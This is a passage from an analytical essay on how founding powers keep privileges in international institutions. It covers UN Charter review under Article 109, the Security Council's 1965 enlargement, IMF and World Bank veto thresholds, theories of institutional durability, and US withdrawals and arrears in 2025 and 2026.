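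Sharei says the permanent members quashed reform by threatening to use the veto, although they had no veto in the committee or in the Assembly, where a majority voted repeatedly to wait. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, suggests that the Cold War and too much attention to the veto undermined the attempt. These explanations are compatible. Governments had little reason to spend years preparing a conference if Moscow or Washington was likely to refuse its results, so the five's power to block ratification probably discouraged the earlier steps, which they could not block.

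Lawyers disagree about whether Article 109(3) is still in force. When the Security Council grew, members raised the number of Council votes needed to call a conference from seven to nine in the article's first paragraph, but left "seven" in the third. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains that the General Assembly and the Security Council had already acted on the third paragraph in 1955. The legal scholar Georg Witschel calls the paragraph obsolete. Sharei replies that members kept it because they accepted Australia's argument that they had not fully carried it out. If he is right, the 1955 decision to hold a conference still stands, and members only have to set a date for it.

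The committee's chairman said at its last meeting, in September 1967, that any member could ask the Secretary-General to reconvene it. Some campaigners would rather ask the International Court of Justice to confirm the committee's status. Bellion-Jourdan advises against this, because a case would cause delay and the court might rule against them.

### The Article 109 campaign

In New York in September 2025, an international coalition of civil society groups, also called Article 109, began a public campaign for a review conference, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025), a press release from one of the coalition's funders. The coalition has more than 40 member organisations, including Oxfam International. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly calls the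 conference in 2027 and delegates meet in 2030.

Kazakhstan and The Gambia formally endorsed the idea at the Assembly in September 2025. Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged a review conference, and Romania called for one in 2026. Others have gone less far. Andorra asked candidates for Council seats whether it was time to revise the Charter, Germany answered that the Article 109 initiative was interesting, and Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start preparing possible amendments. A Truthdig article that supports the campaign lists these statements and reports that 148 countries called for UN reform at the September 2025 meeting. Those countries do not necessarily support a conference, since a government can want reform without wanting to reopen the Charter. The publicly committed governments are still far short of the 129 that the first step requires.

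Former leaders have been more willing to speak out than serving ones. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, called for a conference in June.

Some governments worry that a conference held now could produce something worse than the present Charter. The ratification rule reduces this risk, because a weaker Charter would need 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. But a quarrelsome conference could still cast doubt on rules that most states now treat as settled, such as the ban on using force. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* accepts the concern as legitimate, but notes that people have used bad timing as an excuse since 1955.

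The more basic objection is that a conference could not bind the five permanent members. *Reinventing the United Nations* (Daley 2026) concedes that they could refuse to ratify, but points to two occasions when reformers avoided a text's amendment rule by writing a new text. In 1787 the American states needed unanimity to amend their Articles of Confederation, so the delegates in Philadelphia drafted a constitution that would take effect when nine of the thirteen states ratified it. In 1945 governments replaced the League of Nations without amending its Covenant.

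The second precedent works against Daley's argument, because the great powers led the replacement and the new Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it. The first fits the argument better, because the ninth state ratified before Virginia, the largest, had done so. But Virginia and New York followed within weeks, and the remaining holdouts had strong reasons to join. A new organisation without the United States, China and Russia would have much less to offer the states outside it. Powerful states can also build their own substitutes more easily. In January 2026 President Trump launched a Board of Peace, which some governments saw as an alternative to the UN.

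Campaigners have a better precedent, one that followed the Charter's own rules. In the 1960s, all five permanent members ratified an amendment that four of them had declined to support.

### The enlargement of 1963 to 1965

The UN's membership more than doubled between 1945 and 1963, mostly because of decolonisation, while the Security Council stayed at eleven members. On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to add four elected seats, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council* (1963). The resolution called the existing composition "inequitable and unbalanced", and its preamble cited recommendations from the committee meant to arrange the review conference. The committee had not set a date for the conference but had helped prepare a smaller reform under Article 108.

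The table gives each permanent member's vote, as Sharei reports it, and its date of ratification.

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| China (the government in Taiwan) | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1966), the official protocol. It lists 95 ratifications, although 76 were enough for two-thirds. The 76th arrived on 4 June 1965, but the amendments could not take effect until China, France and the United States had also ratified them. They took effect almost three months later, on the day the American ratification arrived.

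A companion amendment enlarged the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's economic work, from 18 members to 27. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, the United States and Britain abstained, and China did not take part, but all five permanent members of the Security Council later ratified it as well.

Sharei attributes the reversals to political pressure during ratification. President Johnson cited the growth in membership when he asked the Senate to approve the amendments, and it approved them 71 to 0. The Soviet Union had argued for years that members should not amend the Charter while the government in Taiwan held China's seat. According to Sharei, Moscow relied on the UN to manage Cold War crises and did not want to stand alone against nearly everyone else. This is plausible, but he infers the Soviet motive from the circumstances and cites no Soviet document.

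The permanent members probably ratified the Security Council's enlargement as much because they gave up little as because they were under pressure. Each kept its seat and its veto, so any one of them could still stop a substantive decision. They did lose some power as a group. The old Council had only six elected members and needed seven votes, so it could not adopt anything unless at least one permanent member voted for it. Since 1965, nine of the ten elected members have been able to carry a procedural decision against all five, but procedural decisions were a small part of what the five cared about.

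The five permanent members accepted two more amendments soon afterwards. One, in force since June 1968, raised the number of Security Council votes needed for a review conference to nine, a change that members had overlooked in 1963. The other enlarged the Economic and Social Council again in 1973, to 54 members. A permanent member that opposes an amendment in the Assembly may therefore still ratify it later. No amendment removing the veto has yet reached the five for ratification, so it is unknown whether any of them would ratify the loss of its own.

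### From 80% to 85% at the Fund and the Bank

The United States has had to change a rule to keep its power to block amendments at the IMF and the World Bank, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council have not had to do so to keep theirs. In 1944, amending either institution's Articles required 80% of the votes, so more than 20% could block an amendment. The United States had well over a quarter of the votes and could lose some without losing its veto.

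European governments were the first to push for an 85% majority at the Fund. In the late 1960s, when members were negotiating the creation of the SDR, the six countries of the European Economic Community, with France the most insistent, wanted to be able to stop the Fund from creating too many. Together they had about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block a decision that required an 85% majority but not one that required 80%. The First Amendment to the Articles, in force from July 1969, set an 85% majority for creating SDRs and for general increases in quotas, while amending the Articles still required 80%.

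In the mid-1970s, IMF members agreed to double the oil exporters' share of quotas without reducing that of other developing countries, so the industrial countries had to give up some of theirs. The American share of votes was about to fall below 20%, and the United States accepted this on condition that amendments also require 85% of the votes. The Second Amendment made that change on 1 April 1978.

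The timing mattered because the margin was small. The new American quota was SDR 8.4 billion out of about SDR 39 billion. With basic votes, that gave the United States about 84,300 of roughly 423,000 votes, or 19.9%. Under the old rule, the other members, with 80.1%, would have had barely enough votes to amend the Articles without it.

The World Bank's members struck the same bargain in February 1989, when a larger Japanese subscription was pushing the American share below 20%. They raised the majority required for amendments from 80% to 85%.

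Raising the threshold itself required an amendment, so other members of both institutions had to vote for a rule that preserved an American veto. In return, the oil exporters and Japan gained shares that the United States could have withheld. The change also lowered the share of votes needed to block an amendment, so European governments could now block one together, as they could already block quota increases.

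The United States has benefited from the change for decades. Under an 80% rule, it would have no veto in either institution today, because the other members hold more than 80% of the votes in both. Members who wanted to restore the 80% rule would need 85% of the votes.

### Blocking one change or every change

An amendment rule can protect particular rights rather than the whole text. Every member must accept an amendment to the IMF's Articles if it would weaken the right to leave the Fund or the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent. The World Bank's Articles similarly protect each member's right to buy a proportionate part of new capital, which lets a shareholder keep its share if it is willing to pay. These clauses protect Liberia as much as the United States, and the usual majority can still amend the rest of the text.

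The founding powers' vetoes cover much more than their own privileges. China can stop a change in the size of the Economic and Social Council, where it has no special rights, as easily as it can stop the abolition of its own veto. A government with this power can demand something in exchange for approving reforms that would do it little harm. The US Congress did this when it held up the IMF's 2010 reform package until the Fund agreed to end its lending exemption.

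There is a reasonable defence for giving each permanent member a veto over every Charter amendment. Amendments bind all UN members, including those that voted against them. If a permanent member could block only changes to its own seat and vote, the other members might create a new body with the power to send troops, without changing the Security Council's rules. A state that insisted on a veto over the use of force would therefore also want a veto over any amendment that dealt with force. This defence does not cover amendments on economic cooperation or the number of elected seats, which the drafters could have left to a two-thirds majority. Evatt drew a similar line between force and mediation in 1945.

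### Change without amendment

Members often change how an institution works without amending its founding treaty. The most drastic case is the General Assembly's decision to seat Beijing in 1971. The government in Taiwan could veto any Charter amendment, but it could not veto this vote, and it lost its seat. Clauses can also become obsolete without being deleted. The Charter still has provisions that allow measures against "enemy states", the losers of the Second World War, without the Security Council's approval. The Assembly declared these provisions obsolete in 1995, and world leaders resolved in 2005 to delete them. They remain because deletion would need a formal amendment and nobody has pressed for one.

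Practice at the Fund has favoured its largest member, the United States. The 1944 Articles were unclear about whether the Fund could set conditions on a country's economic policy before lending to it. The United States insisted that it could, while others thought members should be able to draw on their quotas more or less automatically. The Executive Board largely adopted the American position in 1952, but members did not write it into the Articles until 1969.

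Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also expanded without an amendment. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors learned that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA Board responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and most non-nuclear states have since accepted it one by one. These states took on heavier duties, while the nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm stayed as vague as it had been in 1968.

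Informal limits on the permanent members have depended on their cooperation. France and Mexico propose that the five voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. By May 2026, 118 states supported the proposal, according to Sharei, but France is the only one of the five that has committed to it.

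## Why other states accepted unequal terms, and why those terms lasted

Amendment rules let founding powers block reform, but they do not explain why other governments accepted such rules or why almost all have stayed in these institutions. Political scientists disagree about whether weaker states gained from the bargain and whether powerful ones gave up anything in return.

### Self-binding

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) asks why a country that has just won a great war would build institutions that restrict what it can do. He argues that the leading state binds itself, accepting rules that limit its power in return for other states' consent to its order.

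1. Victory gives the leading state more power than it can expect to keep, so it wants to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.
2. It could dominate the weaker states or abandon them and go home. Domination requires constant threats, and a state that goes home gives up its chance to shape the rules.
3. The weaker states fear both outcomes and will hold back until the leader reassures them.
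4. By joining institutions with them, the leader limits how it uses its power and commits itself to stay.
5. In return, the others accept rules that suit the leader and will still apply when it is weaker.

The weaker states must believe the leader's promise, and Ikenberry gives two reasons why they might. Institutions become harder to leave as governments build other commitments around them. Democracies also make decisions in the open, so foreign officials can see a policy change coming and lobby against it. He contrasts this with 1815, when a proposed security guarantee among the European powers failed, largely because undemocratic governments could not make binding commitments. Russia's policy, for example, depended on the eccentric views of Tsar Alexander.

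Ikenberry also asks why weaker states do not wait for better terms until the leader has declined. He thinks they are least able to wait when the gap in power is widest, because they then have the most to fear from domination or abandonment. A wide gap also makes it easier for the leader to give up short-term gains. In 1945 European governments needed American money and protection immediately.

He makes his strongest claims about relations among the industrial democracies. Glaser (2019) objects that the concept of a liberal order covers only relations among its members and neglects the states outside. The theory also fits the Security Council poorly, because Stalin's government could not reassure other states through open politics, and the veto exempts its holders from decisions that bind everyone else.

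The IMF is a fairer test of Ikenberry's theory, which predicts that a leader will seek advantages that outlast its lead. The United States still has its veto over amendments although its share of the votes has shrunk. But the veto survived only because members later raised the threshold for amendments, so the drafters of 1944 had not secured its survival.

### Did the rules bind the victor?

Randall Schweller, another American political scientist, admired Ikenberry's history but doubted that institutions had restrained the United States. He set out his doubts in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) and defended them the following year in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Institutions, he argued, "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution that relies on its strongest member can discipline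 the weaker ones on that member's behalf, but one that is independent of the strongest member has no means of disciplining it. Schweller thought that trust in America's intentions had kept its allies from turning against it after the Cold War and had made the institutions last.

If he is right, a leading state will keep a rule only while the burden is small. The most expensive promise the United States made at Bretton Woods was to support fixed exchange rates by selling gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. By 1971 those governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover, and on 15 August President Nixon stopped the sales without seeking the Fund's approval. The Fund's members released the United States from the promise in the amendment of 1978, which made floating exchange rates lawful and also secured its main privilege, the veto, by raising the threshold that protects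 it.

Smaller limits have held better. For example, the United States stayed in the World Bank after the Bank adopted a lending plan for China over American objections.

Robert Jervis of Columbia University conceded that institutions cannot stop a great power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He argued that they matter earlier, because they influence what leaders want and what means they have. Officials get used to working through an institution, and groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, lowered tariffs, which increased trade and so enlarged domestic support for still freer trade. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, and Jervis considers this much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons.

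Schweller replied that this claim is very hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say there would have been more violations without the institution. He proposed a test. If habit and learning keep states following the rules, violations should become less frequent over time, even while the leading state declines. If violations become more frequent as it declines, the institution mostly reflected that state's power.

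### Increasing returns

An arrangement can also last for reasons unrelated to why states accepted it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) describes processes in which each step along a path makes the next more likely, because the cost of switching keeps rising. It illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball drawn is red, two-thirds of the balls are then red. By the hundredth draw, a new ball changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. Early events, which may be accidents, therefore largely determine the outcome.

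Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies drive out others. Each has a counterpart in the institutions founded between 1944 and 1971.

- **Set-up costs.** Once members have paid to create something, they gain most by continuing to use it. A country leaving Intelsat in the 1960s would have needed its own satellites and someone to launch them.
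- **Learning.** People get better at using a system. The IAEA has decades of records and inspection experience that a rival agency would have to build up from nothing.
- **Coordination.** An arrangement becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its neighbours one less potential nuclear power to fear.
- **Adaptive expectations.** People choose what they expect others to choose. In the 1970s a government deciding between Intelsat and its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, had to guess which one its main trading partners would use.

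An invented example shows how these effects can protect unfair terms. An institution has fifty members, and each gains 1 from every other member, or 49 in total. A rival institution has fairer rules, which are worth an extra 10 to every state that joins. Each state that leaves for the rival gains 10, plus 1 from every other state that leaves with it.

| States that leave together | Gain for each state that leaves | Gain for each state that stays |
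|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 49 |
| 1 | 10 | 48 |
| 20 | 29 | 29 |
| 40 | 49 | 9 |
| 41 | 50 | 8 |
| 50 | 59 | – |

If all fifty states moved to the rival institution, each state's benefit would rise from 49 to 59. A state that moved alone would see its benefit fall to 10, and forty that moved together would still get 49 each, so states gain by leaving only if more than forty go together.

The table also shows how such a system could break down. Once twenty states have left, each remaining state gains 29 by staying and could gain 30 by following them, so the rest would leave one by one. But the first twenty would each lose 20 until the others joined them, so they would have to be confident that the others would follow.

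A founding power can make the members' position much harder. Suppose one member, the founding power, is worth 11 to each of the others instead of 1. Each of the other 49 now gains 59 by staying, but would gain only 58 if all 49 left together. Even a unanimous exit would leave them worse off, so the founding power need not worry about a fairer rival as long as it doesn't join one.

Pierson expects this kind of trap to be common in politics because governments make binding rules, and those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage. Politicians also focus on the short term, and many institutions are designed to be hard to change. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had argued that markets rarely lock in a bad choice that people could have foreseen, since investors profit by backing the better option early. Pierson answers that nobody can patent an institution or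 buy shares in its future benefits. By that reasoning, investors could not have profited from paying for a fairer IMF.

Under increasing returns, fairer rivals should fail unless many states move at once. Intersputnik stayed small despite its equal votes, as the theory predicts, though inferior satellites may also have held it back. The theory explains less about why the privileges themselves lasted, because members can stay in an institution and change its voting rules, as Intelsat's members did while its network was growing. To last, an unequal rule also needs protection from reform within the institution.

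### When the powerful can go ahead without the rest

Ikenberry and Pierson both describe institutions that benefit their members. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), argues that a state may join an institution voluntarily and still be worse off than if it had never existed. He attributes this to "go-it-alone power", the ability of a few states to gain by cooperating without the others. Once they do, the others can no longer keep the previous arrangement and must either join on the founders' terms or stay out. His main cases are the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his account, Mexico sought an agreement with the United States because Canada already had one.

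Suppose forty of the fifty states form a new institution whose rules give each founder an extra 15 and take 10 from each latecomer. Each founder gains 54 even if nobody else joins, compared with 49 before, so the founders don't need the other ten. Each of the ten now gains 9 if they all stay outside, or 30 if it alone joins. If all ten join, each gains 39, which is 10 less than before, even though each joined freely.

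The founders in this example never threaten anyone, which distinguishes Gruber's argument from ordinary coercion. They would also go ahead whatever the ten decided, whereas in Ikenberry's account the leader needs the others' consent and makes concessions to get it. Which account fits depends on whether the founders could have managed alone.

In 1964 the United States probably could have built the satellites without Europe, which lacked the technology for a rival system. European governments owned cables and radio links that satellites would compete with, so some of them might have preferred a world without satellites. Their decision to join fits Gruber's argument well, although the Americans still needed European partners at the other end of their calls.

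The argument applies less well to the Security Council. A great-power alliance was a real alternative at San Francisco, as Senator Connally reminded the delegates, but it would have left small states in the position they were already in, with no forum for their complaints.

Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions when traditional theories would expect them to resist, but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number of institutions. A powerful founder is not enough to make outsiders feel they must join an institution. President Trump chairs the Board of Peace and has a veto over its membership and nearly everything it does. He invited 60 leaders, and 25 had signed up by the end of January 2026, none of them a major American ally, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body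 is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The Board could start without the major allies, but its creation did not deprive them of anything they could regain only by joining.

### Legitimacy

The explanations so far assume that governments weigh gains and losses. The political scientist Ian Hurd argues in *After Anarchy* (2007) that states also follow rules because they believe they ought to. Fear and self-interest can produce the same behaviour, but only while the threat or benefit lasts. A state that accepts a rule as legitimate has made it part of its own idea of proper conduct, so its compliance needs less monitoring.

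Hurd argues that the great powers at San Francisco put up with weeks of debate on the veto, which they had no intention of giving up, because they wanted the other delegations to accept the result as legitimate. This explains why the sponsors answered the smaller states' questionnaire and promised them a vote on a review conference.

Belief in the veto explains little about how smaller states voted in June 1945. If they had come to believe in it, some should have defended it on principle once the pressure ended, but governments soon began asking the permanent members to restrain themselves. Still, a government can respect a procedure while disliking its outcome, as New Zealand did when it promised to abide by the Charter despite the pressure. Most governments that criticise the veto today ask for new members or limits on its use, and they still bring wars to the Council.

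Hurd's best evidence is a case in which the Council lost support. In 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya argued that the Council was ignoring international law, and offered a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted such a trial. Both governments agreed in August. No African state could have vetoed the sanctions or outvoted the two governments that wanted to keep them. The case shows that a veto can keep a decision formally in force without making other states enforce it. It does not isolate the effect of legitimacy, because trade interests may also have influenced some African governments.

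Henry Nau of George Washington University makes a related argument in the exchange with Jervis and Schweller. He thinks states trust one another when they share standards for the legitimate use of force, as the democracies of Western Europe and North America do, so both the trust and the institutions depend on members having similar governments. Nau points out that most of the explanation in Ikenberry's theory comes from its own conditions, a wide gap in power and democratic members. Nau's argument could explain why the allies tolerated American privileges at the IMF, but not why states accepted Soviet and Chinese vetoes.

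### The withdrawals and unpaid dues of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second presidency has tested these theories, especially Ikenberry's. The United States formally left the World Health Organization in January 2026, according to Fox News' *UN faces severe cash crisis as Trump admin ramps up pressure*. The same month, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. They include the UN Population Fund and the 1992 treaty that underlies all later climate agreements. The administration had already suspended support for the UN Human Rights Council, UNESCO (the UN's cultural agency) and UNRWA (its agency for Palestinian refugees). Senior UN diplomats learned of the January order from news reports and the White House's social media, according to the Associated Press report *UN says the US has ‘legal obligation’ to fund agencies* (2026).

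The United States also stopped paying most of its dues. In January it owed almost $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, while the next largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million. It paid $160 million in February. In August, after demanding sweeping reforms in exchange for its support, it told Congress that it planned to pay another $850 million (Amiri and Lee, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). On 30 September it still owed $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Congressional Research Service figures summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

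Part of the debt is much older than this administration. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget, but in 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25%, and the difference has accumulated. This weakens Ikenberry's claim that democracies make more believable promises. Open politics lets foreign governments lobby Washington, but it also gives domestic opponents several chances to block a commitment, and a newly elected president can end one by executive order.

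Secretary-General Guterres called the dues a legal obligation under the Charter, but the UN has little power to enforce payment. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela has. The Charter has no such penalty for the Security Council, so a permanent member could stop paying and keep its veto.

The United States has stayed in the Security Council, the IMF, the World Bank and the IAEA, where it has a veto, a blocking share or a designated seat. It decided to leave the WHO, UNESCO and the Human Rights Council, where it had one vote like any other member. This is what Schweller would expect of a state that follows rules when they favour it. The administration instead objected to these bodies' work on climate, migration and what it called "woke" causes. The two explanations are compatible, since a government is more likely to leave a body whose decisions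 it dislikes if it cannot block them.

Other states' behaviour fits Schweller's side less well. Under the realist theory he defended, which comes from Robert Gilpin, a leader's institutions weaken when rising powers challenge them, but here the challenge has come from the leader, the United States. China's assessed share of the UN's regular budget is now 20%, close to the American 22%, and China had paid its dues up to the beginning of 2026. The UN said that the bodies the United States was leaving would continue their work. France and Britain have moved some humanitarian money to defence, but they have not followed the United States out of the UN's agencies. Two years is too short for the test Schweller proposed, but so far most members have kept to the rules while the United States has broken them.

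Ikenberry wrote his main defences before these withdrawals. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reassessed the book in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and other developments. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, he acknowledged that the order was in crisis but expected it to outlast American dominance, because many other states, including rising ones, have a stake in open trade and common rules. His defenders can add that he never claimed institutions make it impossible for a leading state to break its promises. *After Victory* treats restraint as a matter of degree, and its first chapter ends by predicting that states that work through institutions will keep their power longest. If he is right, American influence should shrink as other governments stop trusting American commitments. American allies' poor response to the Board of Peace is an early sign that this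 may be happening.

This is a reasonable defence of the order's durability, but accepting it means accepting much of Schweller's point about restraint. If other states maintain the institutions because they find them useful, increasing returns explain the institutions' survival better than American self-binding does.

*Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of Ikenberry's later book *Liberal Leviathan*, describes the postwar order as a set of bargains in which the United States provided other states with services such as security and open markets. If the United States provides less, the others have a good argument for reducing its privileges, but they cannot reduce them at the IMF or in the Security Council without American consent.

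## Why some privileges shrank and others did not

The United States can still block any cut to its privileges at the IMF, but its share of the Fund's votes has fallen by about two-fifths since 1944. The five permanent members of the Security Council have kept their vetoes, while the United States has lost its majority in Intelsat. The table compares these cases. Its 1944 IMF shares are based on the contributions that delegates accepted at Bretton Woods, including the Soviet Union's, though it never joined the Fund.

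| Founding power | Legal form | Starting advantage | Advantage now | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five permanent members, Security Council | Names in the Charter | 5 vetoes on a Council of 11 | 5 vetoes on a Council of 15 | Four new elected seats in 1965 |
| United States, IMF | Weighted votes | 28.0% of votes and a veto over amendments | 16.49% and the same veto | Quota reviews; a higher threshold saved the veto in 1978 |
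| United States, World Bank | Weighted votes | About 31% and a veto over amendments | 15.98% and the same veto | Capital increases; a higher threshold saved the veto in 1989 |
| Britain, IMF | Weighted votes | 13.4% | 4.03% | Quota reviews and new members |
| Designated members, IAEA Board | A criterion the Board applies | 13 of 23 seats | 13 of 35 seats | New elected seats in 1963 and 1973 |
| Nuclear-weapon States, NPT | A cut-off date | Lawful arsenals under a 25-year treaty | Lawful arsenals with no end date | The 1995 extension |
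| United States, Intelsat | An interim majority | 61% of votes and the management | None | New terms in 1973, then competition and privatisation |

Britain's economic decline has reduced its IMF voting share by more than two-thirds but left its formal power in the Security Council unchanged. Legal form explains much of the difference. Other countries' quotas can grow faster than Britain's, so its share can shrink a little at each review without anyone cutting its quota. The veto cannot be reduced gradually, so UN members would have to abolish it, and Britain would have to ratify the change.

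Legal form does not explain why the American voting share fell further at the Bank than at the Fund. The two institutions began at the same conference with nearly identical voting rules.

### Alternatives and the pace of change

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that whether a privilege shrank depends on what the institution does. A government that wants to give development aid can do it alone or through dozens of other banks and agencies. These alternatives to working through an institution are called outside options. If the World Bank denies a government a fair share of votes, that government can take its money elsewhere, so the Bank has a reason to accommodate it.

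Rescuing a country from a financial crisis is harder to do alone. The lender needs a lot of money at short notice, access to sensitive information about the borrower, and the political cover of a broad membership when it imposes unpopular conditions. A dissatisfied member of the Fund therefore has no comparable alternative. Lipscy concludes that institutions with many competitors must adjust or lose members, while those with few can stay unfair for decades and remain important.

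The Fund and the Bank are a good test of this theory because they share most of their members, their original voting rule and their home city. Japan provides the clearest case. Lipscy noted in a Stanford News Service interview, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, that Japan had the world's second-largest economy in 1980 but ranked fifth in IMF votes. In the early 1980s it began demanding more votes in both institutions and threatened to withhold contributions. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but at the Fund it had to wait for the review that concluded in 1990, and then it shared second place with Germany.

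The comparison is imperfect because the Bank's members traditionally based their capital subscriptions on their IMF quotas, so the two sets of votes did not develop independently. Japan also had unusual leverage at the Bank, which wanted Japanese money for its loans to the poorest countries. That leverage is part of Lipscy's argument, but a rising country with less to contribute might not have risen any faster at the Bank than at the IMF.

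China's experience fits the theory less well. Outside options should have helped China more at the Bank than at the Fund, but it still has a smaller share of the votes at the Bank. *Still in the woods*, a study of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, found that developed countries gained votes relative to their share of world output in both institutions between 2009 and 2014. Some countries had at least six times as many votes relative to output as others. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) still finds China, India and Indonesia markedly under-represented.

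Lipscy can reply that China built its own banks, as his theory predicts. But the theory is difficult to disprove because it allows an institution either to adjust or to lose ground to rivals. An institution with many competitors that neither adjusts nor declines would count against it. The World Bank may be one, since it has conceded little to China and still lends on a very large scale.

Evidence from other institutions gives the theory mixed support. The United States renegotiated the voting rules of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, by threatening to withhold money, according to Stanford News Service. At UNESCO it demanded more say for the largest contributors and was refused, so it left for nearly twenty years. Lipscy also points to the League of Nations, which gave Germany a permanent Council seat in 1926 and offered other aspirants "semi-permanent" seats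 with unlimited re-election, much like the fixed regional seats now under discussion at the UN. Brazil left the League over this. Members lost relatively little by leaving, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already outside the League.

On this theory, the United States should have kept its authority over ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, because a rival set of names would split the network. It did so for years, despite complaints from developing countries. But in 2016 it let its contract with ICANN lapse, although no rival had emerged. Revelations in 2013 about American surveillance had made the arrangement harder to defend, which suggests that embarrassment, like competition, can sometimes lead a founding power to give up a privilege.

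### When a power can act without the Council

In Lipscy's theory, outside options help dissatisfied states win votes. They can also help a state that already has a veto get the decisions it wants. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), by the political scientist Erik Voeten, models this for the Security Council. In the model, a superpower wants military action that another permanent member dislikes. If the superpower can act without the Council, the other member's veto would not prevent the war and would only remove the Council's influence over it.

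A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let 0 be no action and 100 the full campaign the United States wants, with each point worth 1 to Washington. Russia prefers a small operation of 10 and likes outcomes less the further they are from 10. If a veto means no action, Russia will accept any operation up to 20, because 20 is as far from 10 as 0 is.

Now suppose the United States can fight alongside its allies at a level of 70 without the Council's approval, but loses money, partners and legitimacy by doing so. If those losses amount to 20, acting without the Council is worth 50 to Washington, so it will reject any resolution worth less than that. Russia now compares any resolution with a campaign at 70 and will accept one that authorizes less force.

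| Price of acting without the Council | Value to the United States | What follows a Russian veto | Resolutions both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | –10 | No action | 0 to 20 |
| 60 | 10 | A campaign of 70 | 10 to 70 |
| 20 | 50 | A campaign of 70 | 50 to 70 |

The Charter gives Russia the same veto in all three rows, but its effect differs. In the row for 80, the American threat is not credible, and the veto has its full effect. At 60, the threat is credible, but Washington gains so little from carrying it out that Russia can still bargain for the small operation it prefers. At 20, Russia can hope only for modest limits on a war it does not want.

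The simple version cannot explain why negotiations fail, because both sides would always prefer some resolution to a war without one. Uncertainty can explain it, since Russia may doubt that Washington will accept the consequences of acting without a resolution. A government may also gain at home by voting no. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. *Renegotiating the Liberal Order* quotes Russia's protest that NATO's members "are not entitled to decide the fate of other sovereign and independent States". China called the action a violation of the Charter. In June neither country vetoed a resolution that put Kosovo under UN administration, though China abstained. They had not stopped the war, but the resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty, which was of some value to Russia.

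Voeten's model explains why the United States can get more from the Council than its single veto would suggest. The American position is not unique, since Russia invaded Ukraine without the Council's approval and then vetoed the response. Japan and India gain little from being able to use force without the Council, because they want a permanent seat, which no other body can give them. This may be why the Council has kept the same five permanent members even though states can fight outside it.

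### New banks and their founders

China has been the most active builder of alternatives. Chin and Gallagher (2025), in *China and the Global Economic Order*, describe China as a "rule-taker" during its first two decades in the Fund and the Bank, then a "rule-shaker" inside them and later a "rule-maker" outside. In 2013 China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016 with an authorised capital of $100 billion. Britain, Germany and Australia joined at the start, but the United States and Japan stayed out.

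China subscribed almost $30 billion to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and holds about 26% of the votes. Electing the bank's president, raising its capital or amending its founding agreement requires 75%, so China has a blocking share, as the United States does at the World Bank. China's share is only about one percentage point above the 25% needed to block these decisions. Chinese officials said in 2015 that new members would dilute it, but it has so far stayed above that threshold. Both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese.

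The AIIB also gives its founders a privilege that the World Bank does not. Each of the 57 founding members received 600 extra votes, which later members cannot get. A share costs $100,000 and carries one vote, so a later member would have to buy $60 million of shares to get the same number. The founders' extra votes are a small part of the total, but they matter to small founders, whose governments might otherwise complain about China's weight.

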